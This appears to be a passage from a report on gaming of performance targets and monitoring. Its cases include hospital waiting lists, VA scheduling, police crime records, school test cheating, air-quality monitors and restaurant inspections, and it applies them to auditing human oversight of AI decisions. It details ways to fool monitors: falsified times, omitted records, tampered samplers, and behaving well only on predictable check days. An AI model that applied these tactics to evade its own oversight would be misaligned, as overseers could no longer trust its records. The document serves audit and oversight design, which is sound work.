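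### How trusts met their targets

Ambulance response times showed the clearest statistical evidence of gaming. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. If crews simply drive as fast as they can, the number of calls they reach in each successive minute should fall gradually, with some random variation. These trusts' records instead showed a spike at eight minutes, most likely because somebody had changed the times of calls that took between eight and nine minutes so that they met the target.

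Trusts also had some choice over which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they classed as immediately life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, which is hard to explain by differences among patients. The rules were unclear about when the clock started.

Hospital emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Under a separate target, hospitals had twelve hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed. Inspectors found that staff had put trolleys in hallways and redesignated them as beds.

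These tactics affected patients differently. Extra staff treated people faster, but only while the government was measuring. Relabelling trolleys as beds did not improve patients' care. Keeping patients in ambulances outside the hospital delayed help for other people who needed those ambulances, and Bevan and Hood cite a news report of a death after such a delay.

For planned operations and first appointments, staff could alter the waiting list itself. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine trusts had made "inappropriate" adjustments affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three of the trusts had been doing so for about three years or more. Some of the adjustments came from junior staff following a mistaken procedure, while others looked deliberate. In five of the nine cases, the adjustments came to light only under pressure from outsiders.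 In 2002 the Audit Commission, another public auditor, spot-checked 41 trusts. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

Bevan and Hood conclude from figures like these that a significant minority of trusts gamed their targets, between 7% and 33% depending on the study. The range mixes different kinds of evidence. The 7% refers to the three trusts where auditors found signs of intent, and the 33% refers to the ambulance trusts with suspicious response times. Neither figure includes the 16 trusts with errors that the auditors did not call deliberate, although some of those errors may have been convenient for the trusts. Bevan and Hood say they cannot estimate how many managers belonged to each type.

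### The audit hole

They could not estimate it because trusts supplied much of the data on which the government rated them, and nobody systematically audited that data. They call this gap the "audit hole". Central units checked that the returns were complete and consistent, but those checks would not catch a plausible false figure. Evidence of gaming turned up haphazardly, through anecdotes or inquiries into other matters.

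The inspectorate's patient survey provided one independent check on reported waiting times. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been dealt with in that time. Some of the 19-point gap may have causes other than gaming. Patients may misjudge a long wait, or count from the moment they walked in. The National Audit Office also found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the times, often on computer systems older than the target. The gap was still large enough to justify sending auditors into the hospitals, but no systematic audit followed.

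Bevan and Hood raise the possibility that the government preferred not to know about gaming. They compare it to Admiral Nelson, who is supposed to have put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to retreat. In the Soviet economy, the officials who supervised factories answered for the same output figures as the factories did, so they tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it. English ministers had a similar motive because they had promised shorter waits. Bevan and Hood cite no document in which anybody decided not to look, so this is an inference from motive. An AI regulator could have the same motive if it had assured the public that people supervise high-risk systems, since proving that the logs were empty would embarrass it.

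### Waiting lists at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

Investigators in Phoenix, Arizona, did find the documents. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. In 2014 its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined the Phoenix system after complaints of mismanagement and of deaths among patients waiting for care. The main complainants were two of the system's doctors, one of them retired. For the office's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), investigators reviewed more than a million emails and interviewed 79 staff who worked on scheduling.

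The clerks who booked appointments also entered the dates used to calculate waits. For an existing patient, the official wait began on the date the patient wanted to be seen. If a veteran phoned on 1 March hoping to come in at once, and the first opening was on 20 April, the clerk was supposed to enter 1 March, which gave a wait of 50 days. But 30 of the 40 primary-care schedulers and supervisors whom investigators asked said they based the date on what was available. A clerk would find the opening, ask the veteran whether it would do, leave the program, and come back in to enter 20 April as the date the veteran wanted, which made the recorded wait zero. In official data for the 2013 financial year, 66% of existing patients' primary-care appointments had a recorded wait of zero days.

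If a long wait still got into the system, supervisors had clerks review a report that listed it. Eleven staff said they "fixed" such appointments, or were told to, by rebooking the same slot with a later desired date.

A new patient's measured wait began only when a clerk created an appointment or added the patient to the official electronic waiting list. Twenty-eight staff said they had printed out patients' details or received the printouts, and some kept them in their desks for days or weeks. The Inspector General found about 1,400 veterans on the official list and over 3,500 more who were waiting but not on it. Clerks destroyed the printouts after dealing with them because they contained personal information, so nobody could later work out how long those patients had waited.

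Managers and doctors had money at stake. Primary-care doctors' performance pay depended partly on how soon their next appointments were available. The director had made access to care her "Wildly Important Goal", and posters around the building showed how each clinic was doing. She reported dramatic gains in her 2013 self-assessment, and received a 1.5% pay rise and an award of $8,495 based on her rating. The clerks described pressure from above to keep every wait under 14 days.

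To test the director's claims, the VA Office of Inspector General drew random samples of completed appointments and searched the files for the earliest sign that each patient had asked for care.

| Measure, summer 2013 | Hospital's figure | Estimate from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-care patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted | 86% | 59% |
| New primary-care patients seen within 14 days | 50% | 16% |

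Even the lower figures are too kind to the hospital, because the samples left out everyone who was still waiting.

Some of the emails suggest that bad administration could also produce a good figure. In February 2014 the head of primary care tried to explain why the share of new patients seen within 14 days had dropped from 50% to 35%. His best guess was that the clerks had become more efficient. Earlier they had worked through the waiting list so slowly that they filled only the openings in the next few weeks, which kept the share of early appointments high. Once they started to fill later openings as well, more veterans got appointments and the share fell. He had asked whether the clerks had orders to hold back later bookings and was told they did not. When a doctor in Hawaii wanted to know how Phoenix had cut its waits so sharply, the head of primary care asked a colleague whether he could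 just say "smoke and mirrors".

The scheduling software could have recorded who changed what, but some of its audit controls were switched off. VA turned them on, in Phoenix and nationwide, at the investigators' request. Staff had noticed dead patients reappearing on the waiting list, and an employee thought that coworkers might be altering the records. Using the new audit trail, investigators found that an automatic routine had changed the seven altered records they could review, because nobody had entered a date of death in the patient's main file. They could not determine who or what had made changes before the controls were turned on.

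VA headquarters had known about the tricks for years and had described many of them in a 2010 memo. It also required each facility's director to certify every year that scheduling followed policy. In 2013 the directors resisted because they worried about certifying results that the Inspector General might later find inaccurate. Headquarters waived the requirement and let them complete a checklist instead. Of 128 facilities, 115, including Phoenix, reported that they were identifying and avoiding improper scheduling. A national audit the following year found that 76% of facilities had at least one case of staff being told to enter a false desired date. A single case was enough for a facility to be counted, and the audit and the checklists covered different sets of sites. Still, the directors' reluctance to certify was probably better evidence about the data than the checklists were.

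Investigators identified 28 patients in Phoenix with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not establish that the delays caused the deaths. VA took back the director's raise and award, removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts and set out to contact 2,881 waiting veterans. It also agreed to routinely check randomly chosen appointments. By August 2014 the Inspector General had opened investigations at 93 sites and reported that manipulation was prevalent. Those sites had all attracted allegations, so the national audit better indicates how widespread the practice was.

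### Crimes missing from police records

Staff can also distort a record by leaving things out. *Crime Recording* (2014), by HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examines this problem in all 43 regional forces. The police record the crimes that the public reports to them, and for years the government judged them by those records. The Home Secretary abolished the national crime-reduction targets in 2010, but the culture of chasing figures continued. HMIC acknowledges that it had strongly promoted that culture itself.

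Channel 4 News (2014) reported that James Patrick, then a police constable, told a parliamentary committee in 2013 that London's Metropolitan Police manipulated its crime figures. He later resigned. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the figures' status as National Statistics, its mark of quality.

HMIC's auditors mostly started from police logs of incidents that people had reported, because unrecorded crimes don't appear in the crime record. In a nationally representative sample of 6,880 reported crimes, they found that police had failed to record 19%, which implies over 800,000 unrecorded crimes a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. The auditors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel recorded crimes and judged 664 of them wrong, including over 200 concerning rape.

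HMIC looked for hard evidence of dishonest manipulation and found relatively little. It blamed recording failures mainly on weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. In one case, a woman called at night to report someone scraping at the lock of her patio door. The officers recorded no crime, saying they could not know what the person had intended, although the rules required them to record an attempted burglary. In 34 of the 43 forces, frontline staff received no basic training in recording crime. HMIC also found that 96% of the recorded crimes it reviewed were correctly classified, which is evidence against a general scheme to make crimes look less serious.

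On the other side, a fifth of a group of 8,600 police staff said in HMIC's online survey that they had felt pressure in the previous six months not to record certain crimes, according to Channel 4 News. Public Sector Executive, a trade magazine, reported that 39% of those who made recording decisions mentioned performance and other pressures. Respondents chose to take part, so neither percentage describes the police as a whole, and nobody came forward with firm proof. But several forces admitted that pressure had distorted their recording in the past, and the parliamentary committee called the evidence on targets incontrovertible. The police chiefs' response, NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), also names "target culture", alongside workload and misunderstanding of the rules.

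Pressure from targets and ignorance of the recording rules can both affect the same officer. A sergeant who has never learned the rules properly and has spent a career under targets does not need to be told to leave a doubtful burglary out of the record. To separate pressure from ignorance, an auditor could compare the mistakes that made a force's figures look better with those that made them look worse, since ignorance alone should produce a fair number of both.

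In the forces that handled cancelled crimes best, a small group of independent experts made the decisions, while in those with the most serious errors, the people deciding were not independent of the investigation. HMIC therefore recommended that each force's crime registrar, the official responsible for applying the recording rules, report directly to the deputy chief constable. Some forces improved quickly. Inspectors estimated in June 2013 that Kent Police had failed to record about one crime in ten, and by January 2014 they found its recording substantially more accurate.

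Crime recording also improved nationally. A 2024 letter from the statistics regulator, Humpherson, *Review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics*, describes "significant improvements" since 2014. Repeated audits against an independent source probably explain much of the improvement, though new training and the end of national targets may also have helped. But in *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), the Office for Statistics Regulation warns that the Home Office still does too little to oversee the quality of the forces' data, and sets out improvements it wants before it reassesses the figures' status.

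### The evidence that targets worked

The case for the English health targets is strong despite the gaming. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Long waits had been a problem for forty years before the targets. REF's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, a case study of the research's influence, notes that the four health services were very similar except in how governments ran them. Only England published star ratings and tied them to managers' careers. The writer Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE (the London School of Economics) quotes in its account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked, because they made managers concentrate on waiting times.

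Emergency care improved too. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people came in. The National Audit Office found evidence that the shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

The waiting times were the hospitals' own figures, which is a reason to doubt them, but a separate patient survey also showed improvement. The share of patients reporting times within four hours rose 8 points, from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. The official share rose about 18 points, from 77% in 2002 to nearly 95% in spring 2004. The periods don't match exactly, but on these numbers patients confirmed a little under half of the official improvement.

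Kelman and Friedman (2009) searched for distortions in English emergency care under the four-hour target and found little. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye later estimated that the target saved lives. Systematic studies like these should count for more than reports of tricks at particular hospitals when judging the target's overall effect. But they concern emergency care, so they would probably miss harm in a clinic with no target of its own, such as the one where eye patients lost their follow-up appointments.

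The most reasonable reading is that the targets produced both gaming and real improvement. To see what follows, suppose an AI system refuses 1,000 benefit claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Caseworkers properly review 40% of the refusals and catch 20 of the errors. An auditor then requires the office to review every refusal. The log soon shows a 100% review rate, but caseworkers properly review only 60% and click through the rest. The log is now false for 400 claims, yet the office catches 30 errors, ten more than before. Abolishing the requirement because of the gaming would leave those ten people with wrong refusals.

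Now suppose the office had also been paying for an advice service that caught half of the errors caseworkers missed. Before the audit, caseworkers missed 30 errors and the service caught 15 of them, so 15 got through. After the audit, managers see a log that marks every refusal as reviewed, and they close the service to save money. Caseworkers now miss 20 errors, and all 20 get through. The caseworkers' reviews have improved, but more people are wrongly refused because managers believed the log. The harm from a gamed figure therefore depends a good deal on which other safeguards people drop because they trust it.

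Rewarding oversight logs may also do less good than rewarding short waits did in England. Patients value a shorter wait in itself, so a hospital that met the target honestly had to benefit them. An approval click or a four-minute pause does almost nothing in itself for the person whose claim the office is deciding, so the case for rewarding logs depends almost entirely on whether doing so prompts extra scrutiny.

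### Three proposed remedies

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets because the alternatives also have well-known problems. They proposed three changes meant to make gaming harder, but tested none of them.

Their first proposal is to make checks less predictable. The government would publish how it assesses trusts and, afterward, what it had examined, but not exactly what it would examine next. They compare this to speed cameras, since drivers may know where a camera is without knowing whether it is working or what speed triggers it. According to Lazear's model, this would help only where the expected penalty is large enough to deter.

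Another proposal is to close the gap in auditing by having an independent body audit performance data. The police inspections fit this proposal well, but the veterans' hospitals suggest that finding the problem may not be enough. The VA Office of Inspector General had published 20 reports on waiting times and access to care since 2005. VA rejected some of the recommendations, and local directors did not always carry out the ones it accepted. The regional office found the Phoenix hospital breaking the scheduling rules in January 2012 and again in May 2013, and then demanded monthly progress reports. In July 2014 the hospital still did not fully comply.

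Finally, Bevan and Hood want inspectors to visit in person, partly at random, and to talk to people. They cite research on American and Australian nursing homes in which staff gave inspectors a useful tip during nearly every inspection. In Bristol, staff were distressed by what was happening in children's heart surgery, and a visitor might have heard about it. Statistical monitoring alone can miss someone who knows the threshold. A method applied later to old records would have picked out Shipman in 1988, but if he had known about it, he could probably have kept his killings below the level that triggered an alarm. When Bevan and Hood wrote, the English system was moving instead toward self-assessment and data that inspectors could read from the office.

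The known cases fit the argument for visits, since doctors exposed Phoenix and a constable spoke up about the Metropolitan Police. But they are a biased sample, because gaming that no employee reports is much less likely to become known. Managers can also manipulate visits as well as figures. The regional team that visited Phoenix in May 2013 noted that close oversight by a manager in the scheduling department had limited its review. To learn how caseworkers really use the "approve" button, inspectors will need to talk to them without their manager in the room.

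## Statistical studies of reporting, monitoring and inspection

The police inspectors found unrecorded crimes by checking a second record, the log of what the public had reported. Economists have applied the same idea to whole school systems and national monitoring networks. Some compare an organization's reports with data it did not control. Others compare its behavior when it expected a check with its behavior when it did not.

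Unlike most inquiries, statistical studies can show how common a practice is, but the researchers don't read emails or question clerks. A pattern that looks like gaming may have an innocent cause, so a study's value depends mostly on how well it rules that cause out.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Every May, pupils in Chicago's public elementary schools take a multiple-choice exam. Afterward, school staff "clean" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gives them a chance to change answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for signs that staff had changed answers in over 35,000 classrooms between 1993 and 1999.

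One sign is a large gain in scores that disappears the next year, because pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against all others from 0 to 1 and calculated

> (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.05 the next gets about 1.8, while a class in the middle both years gets 0.5. Pupils who had an excellent teacher might go from 0.95 to 0.6, which gives about 1.1. The other sign is a pattern in the answers. Half a class may give the same answers to a run of difficult questions, or pupils may get the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

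Both signs can occur by chance. They are largely unrelated in most classrooms, but the share with a sharp rise and fall in scores jumps among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt treat this excess as cheating, which they estimate happened in 4–5% of classrooms a year.

The true figure is probably higher. To test the method, they altered pupils' answers in the data. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the changes only 4% of the time. Even when they corrected six answers for half the class, it missed the changes in over 40% of cases. It rarely produced false positives, flagging a simulated excellent teacher with similar gains only 2% of the time.

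In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions of cheating against new data. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how specially trained staff retested 117 classrooms a few weeks after the exam and kept the answer sheets away from the schools. The table gives average reading scores in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Classrooms | Gain from 2001 to the 2002 exam | Change from exam to retest |
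|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and math together) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

This study deals with innocent explanations better than most studies of gaming do. Pupils might have tried less hard on a retest that didn't count, but scores in the randomly chosen classes didn't drop sharply. Large gains might also tend to fade on their own, but the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept theirs.

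Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached national norms in reading, and soon afterward it began to hold back low-scoring pupils in certain grades. Suspected cheating then rose in low-scoring classrooms but not in high-scoring ones, where these policies posed little risk. In a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of suspected cheating by 0.43 percentage points, from a base of 1.1% per test. A fairly weak threat was enough to produce this effect, since the city did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years. Teachers cheated most for pupils somewhat below the national middle, whose scores could most easily help the school reach the 15% threshold.

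Access to the record also mattered, as teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Reviewers or their managers have a similar opportunity when they can fill in an oversight log after the fact.

An auditor of oversight logs could combine weak signs in the same way. Identical wording in hundreds of written reasons may only mean that the cases were alike, and a sudden drop in review time may mean that the software improved. An office that shows both should be examined more closely. The auditor could have a sample of its cases decided again under the auditor's control, much like the retest. The Chicago simulations suggest that an office that faked only a modest share of its reviews would usually pass the first screen.

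### Blue sky days in Chinese cities

From 2000, large Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index, and the government counted a day with a score of 100 or less as a "blue sky day". From 2003, a city needed 292 blue sky days a year (80%), among other criteria, to qualify as a national model city. A city with 290 in late December therefore needed only two more. The government raised the requirement to 85% in 2007.

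*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined the air pollution scores of 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009. It found a break at 100, with suspiciously few days scoring just above it, and the break was larger after 2003. Before they won the award, winning cities that were close to their target were especially unlikely to report a score just over 100 in the last quarter of the year. Ghanem and Zhang found similar anomalies around the cutoff in about half of the cities they studied.

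A gap in pollution scores just above the cutoff suggests that somebody adjusted the numbers, as the spike at eight minutes did in English ambulance records. A city short of a few blue sky days could have cleaned its air by closing factories in December, but that would lower scores generally. Officials can't control the wind and traffic well enough to turn a 102 into a 98 on a particular day.

The index was still informative, however. Chen and colleagues found that it moved with two measures the cities didn't control, visibility and haze seen from satellites. Officials seem to have adjusted the figures for days near the cutoff and left most others alone. If firms game oversight logs in this way, an auditor who is told only what share of reviews lasted at least four minutes will see the most distorted part of the data. The full list of review times would still be useful, and would show any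 suspicious cluster at 4:01.

### Monitors that stop on bad days

Missing entries can also make a record misleading. In the United States, state and local agencies run the monitors used to judge whether their own counties meet federal air standards. A monitor can usually miss up to 25% of its required readings each quarter, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ignores the missing days when it determines whether a county complies.

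In September 2013, the closure of two lanes to the George Washington Bridge in a political vendetta caused huge traffic jams in New Jersey. An air pollution monitor in nearby Jersey City was out of action for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. One gap proves little, so Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether the same monitor also tended to stop at other times when officials expected dirty air. They identified those times from the public pollution alerts that local governments issue based on their own forecasts.

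The Jersey City monitor normally recorded data on 88% of days. Around 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that share fell by about 10 percentage points over a seven-day window, and by almost 29 points on the alert day and the day before. To test whether chance could explain the overall drop, Mu and colleagues moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. Only 1.4% of the shuffled versions produced a difference as extreme.

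They then tested 1,359 monitors in the same way. With that many tests, a 5% threshold would flag about 68 monitors even if every agency were honest, so a list of suspicious monitors isn't enough to show gaming. But they found many more small probabilities than chance would produce, and the suspicious monitors formed clusters in 14 metropolitan areas, although the test did not use location. A monitor was also 64% more likely to be suspicious if its county was already violating the standards.

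EPA officials offered a harmless explanation, suggesting that agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance would defeat its purpose, because the monitors then missed the peaks. They also tried several machine-learning models, but none could predict the gaps from the weather. This makes deliberate shutdowns the more likely explanation for at least some of the clusters, but the data cannot show what any particular technician intended.

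The missing readings make the official average too low, whatever the motive. Mu and colleagues used readings from nearby monitors to estimate the missing ones at the suspicious sites. Estimated fine-particle pollution was above the level of the annual standard on 23% of the days they could estimate.

Oversight logs have gaps too, for instance when a logging service fails or a team switches to a manual process during a rush. An auditor who calculates the review rate from the existing entries assumes the missing days were like the others. It would be safer to ask how many cases the office handled during the gaps and to sample those cases separately.

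### Nursing-home staffing and payroll data

For years, US nursing homes reported their own staffing levels on a form covering the two weeks before an inspection, and the government used these figures in its public five-star ratings. In 2018, the government began using daily payroll records instead. That July, Kaiser Health News reported that seven in ten of the more than 14,000 homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%.

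Some of the difference may arise because the payroll figures leave out meal breaks and unpaid overtime. The old figures could also have been true for the two weeks they covered. Inspectors come unannounced but roughly once a year, so managers can guess when a visit is near. In a 2019 Health Affairs paper, Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski found in the payroll data that staffing rose around inspections and fell afterward. They also found much lower staffing at weekends, which a two-week total would not show.

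Payroll is harder to inflate than a form because other people rely on it. A nursing home that invents a nurse must also explain her wages to its accountants and the tax authorities. Likewise, the most useful second record for an AI auditor may be one that the firm keeps for another purpose. For example, the document server's access records would show whether caseworker 0417 opened the payslip, unless the firm has learned that auditors check them.

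### Cleaner air on scheduled days

An organization that knows when a monitor will run can game it without falsifying or omitting a reading. Many American air monitors sample particles only one day in six, which costs about half as much as sampling daily. The EPA publishes each year's sampling calendar in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements of haze to compare monitored days with the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, haze averaged 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The difference was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the level of the annual standard, and almost zero when a county's recent air had been good.

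Almost nothing else follows a six-day cycle, so ordinary weekly patterns in traffic or factory work cannot explain the gap. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to game, either around monitors that ran every day or around another set that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. After a one-in-six monitor closed, the gap around it disappeared, because pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that people had been holding pollution down on monitored days without moving it to other days.

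It is less clear who those people were. The law penalizes counties, and a single factory would seldom know how close its county was to the limit. Local governments do know, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a pollution warning on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. These warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, probably explain part of the gap. Issuing one is useful, but the timing makes the air look better than it usually is.

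The monitors themselves may have been accurate. If pollution is 1.6% higher on the five unmonitored days in every six than on the monitored day, the recorded average is about 1.3% too low, which matters little for most counties. But if the gap stayed at 7% and ground-level pollution changed in proportion to the satellite's measure, a county with a recorded average of 14.5 micrograms per cubic meter would have a true average of about 15.3, above the annual limit of 15 in force at the time.

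This is a milder, real-world example of the behavior of the simulated firm that behaved well only in audited rounds. It also supports more frequent checks. At sites that sampled one day in three, Zou found an average gap of under 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, though there were signs of gaming at those far from any daily monitor. If an AI auditor reviews the first week of each quarter, the data could be accurate but reflect an unusually careful week. Secretly choosing the weeks afterward would avoid this with almost no extra work, because log entries, unlike air samples, have already been collected.

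### Restaurants that know the inspector is in the building

Restaurant inspections are meant to be a surprise. But inspectors save travel time by checking more than one restaurant in the same hotel, mall or casino during a visit, so often only the first inspection is a surprise.

In *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, Makofske (2018) studied 9,545 inspections of Los Angeles County establishments that shared a building with others. On some days an inspector checked one establishment in the building, and on other days several. The same establishment had 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when it was the only one inspected that day than when several were.

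These figures understate the effect of surprise because the Los Angeles data contained dates but no times. The results for days with several inspections therefore include the first kitchen of each visit, whose staff had no extra warning. The Las Vegas records include starting times, so *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compares 1,312 restaurants' results when they were inspected first in a visit with their results when they were inspected later.

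Restaurants inspected later had an average of 84 minutes between the inspector's arrival and the start of their own inspection. Inspectors gave a restaurant 31% more critical violations and 21% more penalty points when they inspected it first. The difference in points would have been inflated to 46% without comparing each restaurant with itself and adjusting for factors such as the inspector and the hour.

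Inspector fatigue could also produce the same pattern. Ibanez and Toffel's *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017) found that inspectors issued fewer citations at each successive inspection of the day and worked more hastily when running late, according to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018). Makofske therefore repeated the Las Vegas comparison using only those later inspections that began within an hour of the start of the inspector's shift, and the difference hardly changed.

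The types of violation provide even stronger evidence. Staff can start washing their hands properly as soon as they hear that an inspector is in the building, but they can't get rid of a pest infestation or replace the plumbing in an hour and a half. Violations that a reminder could fix were 26% more common in first inspections, while those that nobody could fix the same day were only 5% more common, a difference that could easily be chance. If inspectors were missing violations because they were tired, they should have missed both kinds. The results were much the same after Makofske adjusted for each restaurant's previous score, which makes it less likely that they arose because inspectors went first to the kitchens they suspected.

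When an auditor visits several teams that use AI at one company, the first visit can warn the other teams, as it can when an inspector visits several kitchens in one casino. If the auditor interviews the lending team at 9:00 and the hiring team at 10:30, the hiring team has 90 minutes to learn the questions. Its manager can use that time to remind reviewers to open the source documents while the auditor is watching, but can't give them training they never had or add a document viewer that the software lacks. Audits of several teams should therefore put more weight on things that a team can't change at short notice.

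Makofske suggests sending several inspectors to a building together so that each inspection starts as a surprise. AI auditors could do the same, or at least copy every team's log before the first interview. They should also record the order in which they see the teams. If that order is random and later teams consistently do better across many audits, word of the audit is probably spreading.

From May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona inspected kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video, in sessions scheduled with the kitchens in advance. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared them with kitchens that inspectors still visited in person. Because a camera can easily miss a dirty corner, Makofske focused on five violations that inspectors detect with a test in both formats. Relative to earlier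 levels, the video inspections found 53% fewer of these violations. The decrease reversed completely once inspectors returned in person.

The first in-person visits found 28% more violations in total than visits before the pandemic. This suggests that some kitchens got worse while they faced only video checks. The pandemic disrupted kitchens in other ways, though the comparison with kitchens under ordinary inspection should account for much of that. Many AI audits will probably also be video calls at an agreed time, with documents the firm sends beforehand. Trials that randomly assign announced and unannounced visits can test the effect of advance warning more directly.

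### Automatic monitors and blocked inlets

One response to doctored records is to replace the people who keep them with automatic monitoring. From 2012, China moved its air monitoring in stages to automatic stations that send readings directly to the national government. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) made 654 separate comparisons of readings from just before and just after the switch. Reported concentrations of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

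Greenstone and colleagues found that reported air pollution rose 35% as soon as cities' monitoring changed, which is too sudden for the air itself to have become that much dirtier. If the new equipment had simply read higher than the old, the increase should have been about the same everywhere. It was larger in poorer cities and in those where the air had actually been dirtier. Underreporting before the switch explains that pattern better, though the instruments could still account for some of the increase.

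Officials then found other ways to lower the air pollution readings. In early 2016, the head of a district monitoring station in Xi'an kept a key to the automatic station and memorized the computer's password. He and his staff repeatedly went in and stuffed cotton gauze into the air samplers, which still accurately measured whatever air reached them. His superior had told him to bring the numbers down, and knew what he was doing but did not stop him. Staff later deleted the security video, and a court convicted the officials in 2017. In 2018 another court convicted 16 people in the city of Linfen, who had blocked or sprayed water on the equipment at six stations about a hundred times in a year.

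These cases show that automatic recording can be gamed, but not how often, since they are known only through prosecutions. Under the old system, an official could falsify a reading at a desk, while the men in Xi'an needed a key, several accomplices and repeated visits, and risked prison. Automation probably reduced gaming a good deal and shifted what remained toward the equipment and its surroundings, so the cases don't suggest that China should have kept the old system.

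For oversight logs, the equivalent of automation is software that records when a reviewer opened a case, which documents were on the screen and when the decision came. This would stop a manager from typing in invented review times, but a caseworker could still leave the payslip open in another window while answering email, or have a script scroll through it. The software would record the open window and the scrolling correctly, just as the samplers in Xi'an correctly measured the air that came through the gauze.

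Auditors therefore still need something to compare automatic records with. Mu and colleagues could explain 81% of the variation in American air monitors' fine-particle readings using the readings of other monitors within 20 miles, so a station that reports oddly clean air stands out. To check a benefit office in the same way, an auditor would have to find a comparable office, perhaps one that handles similar claims with the same AI system. If the two offices' override rates differ widely, the auditor has a good reason to decide some of the claims again.

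## Randomized trials of audit design

Two benefit offices with different override rates may also differ in their staff, claimants or software, so comparing them can't settle whether audits caused the difference. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by randomly assigning organizations to different kinds of audit. With enough organizations, the groups start out similar, so a later difference between them most likely comes from the audit. Such trials are rare because a regulator usually has to agree to treat similar firms differently for a year or more. The most useful ones concern factories, village roads, schools and hospitals, and none involved AI.

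### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report the results to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the board decertify auditors who filed false reports.

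Nobody involved thought the audits were reliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. At a textile plant, the most common kind, taking the required samples and having a laboratory analyze them would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the samples. The board barely looked at the reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. Their trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of the plants into a new system for two years and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

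- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Such a second, independent measurement is called a back-check. Auditors knew the percentage but not which plants the engineers would visit.
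- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the accuracy bonus cost the fund nothing extra. But if every auditor became honest, paying by rank would mean that chance differences between readings decided who got the lower fee.

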